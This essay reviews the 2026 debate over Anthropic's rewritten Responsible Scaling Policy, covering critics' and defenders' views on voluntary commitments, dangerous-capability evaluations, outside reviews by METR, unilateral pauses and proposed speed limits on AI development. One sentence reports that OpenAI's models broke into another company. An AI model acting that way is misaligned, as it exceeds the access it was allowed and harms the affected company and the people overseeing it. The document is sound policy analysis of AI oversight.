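Karnofsky also wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like an alternative. In February he thought it did not, because some companies close behind would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity, but he added that this could change. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, and Karnofsky never named the companies he had in mind, so they may not be among the four. Still, it is harder than it was in February to assume that other companies won't change their behaviour.

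Hubinger changed his mind about the plan's chances. When Habryka confronted him with his old comments, he agreed that people should "downweight the theory of change of RSPs now". He did not think this contradicted his 2023 plan, which had always depended on regulation, and said the third version of the RSP relied on transparency instead. His account is consistent, but he had also expected early RSPs to give safety advocates the influence to get laws passed. The plan may have failed because politics turned against it, or because the promises never brought that influence.

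Thomas criticised the original design more harshly, calling it "a pretty bad way for responsible AI developers to set safety policies" in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought it led staff to work on the wrong things and distorted their judgement. He also thought outsiders had given Anthropic too little feedback on whether its commitments were good for safety. He expects the new policy to rely more on outside criticism.

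It is unclear how much outside criticism can do. One commenter who liked the move away from unilateral promises noticed that each Risk Report has to weigh benefits against risks, but that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead even if it concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits. The commenter also asked whether the public would ever hear about a delay, since nobody could give Anthropic credit for one it kept secret. Anthropic announced a delay in November.

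A less friendly commenter could not imagine METR telling Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to deploy and Anthropic obeying. The commenter thought outside evaluators give Anthropic useful information and make it look careful, but never force it into a decision against its interests. METR's October reviews did not test this view, because METR agreed that the risk had been low.

The AI safety researcher known as davidad went further than any of the Anthropic employees. He thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have been "baby steps toward a multilateral agreement". He no longer found that plausible, and wrote that racing was now best for most people alive, as well as for profit. Sam Bowman, of Anthropic, agreed with the part about voluntary commitments. He said the company had misjudged how politics would develop, which he found sad, but that its new commitments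 still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of what it did.

This argument depends on a political forecast that seemed more likely to be right in the spring than in the autumn. If the leading companies want to slow down together, one company's restraint might again help bring about an agreement. But companies saying they would like to slow down does not mean governments are close to agreeing to make them.

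### Losing faith in voluntary promises

Mowshowitz declared that the experiment of a company restricting itself through its own policy was over. But he noted that, by Anthropic's own account, having commitments that were hard to break had been very good for safety, and he hated to see the company give that up.

Karnofsky argued that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz also replied that, if so, companies should commit to more. Karnofsky could answer that governments copy companies' practices rather than their promises, and Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards. Mowshowitz's point applies better to safeguards that no company has built yet, because a company has less reason to build them if it has not promised to.

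He had also lost faith in the tests. He wrote that many people had supported groups like METR and Apollo Research because evaluations could supply the "if" that would trigger a "then". He now expected that when a model passed a test for dangerous abilities, even Anthropic would fall back on "vibes".

Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Its November delay is the closest thing so far. Roger Dearnaley pointed out under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety work. Anthropic is therefore giving up more than it would through the delay alone.

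The delay probably still falls short of the pause Mowshowitz had in mind, and two days after the announcement he was still criticising the company's practices. But it does fit something else he wrote in April, that he had much more hope for a lab taking a particular stand now than for one promising to take a stand later.

Another participant in the February discussion told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine", and planned to write more about "how I was wrong and why". They added that they were only comparing his old views with their own, and that they still disagreed with significant parts of what he was saying in 2026.

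One of the people who wrote METR's original post on RSPs reached a similar verdict that spring. *Have we already lost? Part 2: Reasons for doom* (2026) recalls the post's vision, in which companies would halt when they saw dangerous abilities and continue if the worries turned out to be overblown. The writer now thought this "seems unlikely to work". The companies that followed Anthropic had mostly written weaker or vaguer policies, many of which did not mention withdrawing a model. xAI had plausibly broken its policy already, and Anthropic then loosened its own.

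The essay's answer to the question in its title was no, but this was a judgment on voluntary policies in general, and the author still considered Anthropic's early policy the strictest. The essay also gives several other reasons for pessimism, including faster AI progress, disappointing results from ambitious safety research and a hostile US administration.

The essay also estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and said that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". One commenter called this an exaggeration, since there are many other AI safety organisations. Even so, Karnofsky, Hubinger, Thomas and Bowman all work for the company whose policy they defend. They know more about how the old policy worked than anyone outside the company, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among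 four independent researchers would be.

Some people drew a lesson about character. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, said he was "slowly coming around" to a darker view of the people running AI labs. He thought he might have predicted Anthropic's and OpenAI's behaviour better if he had assumed that many people in effective altruism resembled Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his circle, for example in being prone to justify breaking promises with shallow utilitarian reasoning. This is a harsh generalisation from one policy change, especially as Anthropic announced the change openly and Thomas admitted that he and his colleagues had shown poor judgement.

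### How well did the sceptics predict this?

Habryka correctly predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security standard before it had to meet it. In February 2026 he drew a much broader conclusion: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He meant that nobody had tests clear enough to act as triggers, and that the few companies that had made anything like a conditional commitment regretted it.

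This claim was too sweeping, because in its response to Astra six months later, OpenAI partly carried out at least one if-then commitment, though only for hacking.

Habryka wanted the people who had worked on conditional policies to campaign for measures that would slow AI down immediately, such as making developers directly liable for harm, imposing moratoriums on new data centres, and putting taxes or tariffs on chips. He would judge each measure by how much it slowed current AI progress and how much easier it made slowing it further. Above all, he wanted people to talk to policymakers directly about the risk of extinction. In his experience, almost any policymaker who engaged seriously with the subject concluded that the world must prevent artificial superintelligence.

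Karnofsky had seen little political support for slowing AI down, but he thought that testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to match had significantly changed companies' behaviour and made new laws possible. Habryka had claimed that most safety work at Anthropic was oriented around the RSP. When Karnofsky replied that this did not sound "remotely right", Habryka lowered his estimate of the share that the RSP was responsible for to about 15–20%.

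Campos expected the whole framework to be "negative by default", as he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. His complaint about vague thresholds has held up especially well, because by May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its newest model had crossed its weapons threshold. In 2026 a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had warned that the criteria were too ambiguous and had also suggested better ones. Campos had done both in October 2023, and his organisation, SaferAI, was still complaining about vagueness in December 2025.

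It is less clear that his proposal to have experts put numbers on the risk would have worked. If a laboratory trial leaves everyone unsure whether a model helps novices, a panel of forecasters would be unsure too, though they could at least have published how unsure they were.

Jared Kaplan's defence of the new policy comes close to the "white knight" reasoning that Campos warned about. He said that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would most likely "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier". He may be right about Anthropic, but any of its competitors could make the same argument.

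Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's RSP. He asked people to stop being surprised each time he turned out to be right. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe and expensive later had broken that promise when the time came. He made one exception for Demis Hassabis, who he said had turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Google then broke its side of the bargain.

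A LessWrong user asked for a source showing that Yudkowsky had called the RSP empty before 2026, searched for one and found nothing in writing. In the closest remark the user found, Yudkowsky said it would be a "relatively less dignified way to die" if a company failed to keep testing an AI as it grew more powerful. He then asked whether there were "any takers besides Anthropic", which suggests he thought Anthropic's testing was better than nothing.

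Another user remembered hearing him make such predictions, loudly and clearly, to Anthropic staff at a 2024 gathering for readers of the forum, with more than 30 people in the room. So he probably predicted it, but without his exact words nobody can tell how confident he was or what else he predicted that evening. His colleague Nate Soares had publicly rejected the idea of responsible scaling in 2023 because he thought the work was too dangerous, but he did not predict then that Anthropic would go back on its word.

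### METR and GovAI

Chris Painter of METR had mixed feelings about the new policy. He thought Anthropic was moving its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were "not keeping up with the pace of capabilities". He saw this as more evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI. But he liked the emphasis on transparent risk reports and on safety plans that the public could check.

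He also told TIME that he was worried about "frog-boiling". Under the old policy, a model that reached a threshold could temporarily stop development. Without such thresholds, the danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's long uncertainty about the weapons risk suggests that thresholds do not always prevent this. But Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because of even an uncertain threshold, and OpenAI's announcement about Astra gave the public a definite date on which something had changed.

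METR has also moved away from presenting itself as the group that supplies the tests for conditional commitments. Beth Barnes, its founder, wrote in February that METR continually tries to answer how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are. Its approach is to "be boring and neutral and straightforward" and to explain rather than persuade. She hoped its work would help governments respond sensibly if they became more willing to act, find problems in companies' safeguards that the companies had missed, and get incidents published and properly analysed.

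Barnes thought this purpose had been fairly constant, but said she might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments. METR did emphasize them more in 2023, when it presented RSPs as a path to better rules. Habryka said he was "honestly confused" about how METR's work was now supposed to reduce risk, though he thought it was good to help people understand what was going on. Mowshowitz expected the world to be surprised anyway. The October reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report are a good example of what Barnes described. METR questioned Anthropic's monitoring and methods, and could do so partly because the new RSP had created a report for it to review.

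Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, changed their minds within weeks. At first they disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that the company would release a model with unacceptable risks. After a closer look, they decided that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap made up for some of this. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so losing the commitment mattered less to them than to someone who had relied on it.

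They said that whether the change was good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. Anthropic has carried it out fairly well so far, since it has admitted mistakes in its Risk Report and let METR criticise it in public. Other companies' reactions are harder to judge. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more. OpenAI instead added new rules in the autumn, but it did so after its models had broken into another company, so this is weak evidence of how companies react to Anthropic's example.

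### Who still wants companies to bind themselves?

Some commenters on Karnofsky's post defended the old idea of a binding promise. One compared it to nuclear deterrence. Once an enemy has launched its missiles, retaliation helps nobody, but a country promises to retaliate so that the enemy never launches. The commenter argued that Anthropic's promise was likewise supposed to prevent a race, so the downsides of keeping it during a race are no reason to drop it. The commenter was not sure that a credible promise would have prevented the race, but thought that nobody had tried one.

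The comparison has a serious weakness, because retaliation hurts the enemy, whereas a pause by Anthropic would help any competitor that wanted to get ahead. A credible promise to pause could reassure competitors that would also prefer to be careful, but it would not deter the others.

Another commenter argued that it is better to have one company that commits to proving its models are low-risk than to have none, because otherwise not proving it becomes standard practice in the industry. A defender of the new policy answered that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry were meant to prevent this. Someone who had campaigned for a conditional treaty between governments was more pessimistic about both sides' plans, and saw no appetite for such a treaty or for an unconditional pause. They thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to lobbying and raising public awareness.

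In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving revived the idea of a unilateral pause in a different form. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replied to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against such pauses. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its largest training runs and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

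The length of the pause depends on what competitors do, so the company does not have to show that its model has crossed a threshold. This avoids Karnofsky's grey zone and limits how much the company can lose if nobody follows. But competitors could still use even a short pause to catch up and recruit.

Under Alexander's alternative, a company could promise to pause only on certain conditions. Irving argued that such a promise is not necessarily easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence that depends partly on game theory, which companies rarely do. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint about promises that depend on competitors' safeguards. Irving's plan does not fully avoid the problem, since the company still has to decide whether others have really paused, but it can resume training if it is unsure.

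The pause in AI research that the AI Futures Project wants would be conditional too. Lifland argued that a pause would help show China that the US was serious about negotiating, but that if China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

### From thresholds to speed limits

The debate had begun to move away from thresholds before OpenAI's August pause. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Kaplan signed it five months after telling TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. He could consistently oppose stopping alone and still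 want everyone to be able to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

Amodei has since proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. The speed limit is a longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic is trying out. It departs from the original idea of an RSP because it would apply whether or not a test had shown a model to be dangerous. It is cruder than a capability threshold but much easier to check, because nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is.

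He also still believes in voluntary action, and described in more detail how he thinks it spreads. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, but it seems less likely to persuade a competitor to give up months of progress.

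The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Amodei was offering far too little. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, Häggström (2026) changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and said he wanted Amodei to stop the car. He reasoned that if AI had started improving itself and needed six more generations of Claude to reach the abilities he feared, six 14-day waiting periods would add 12 weeks.
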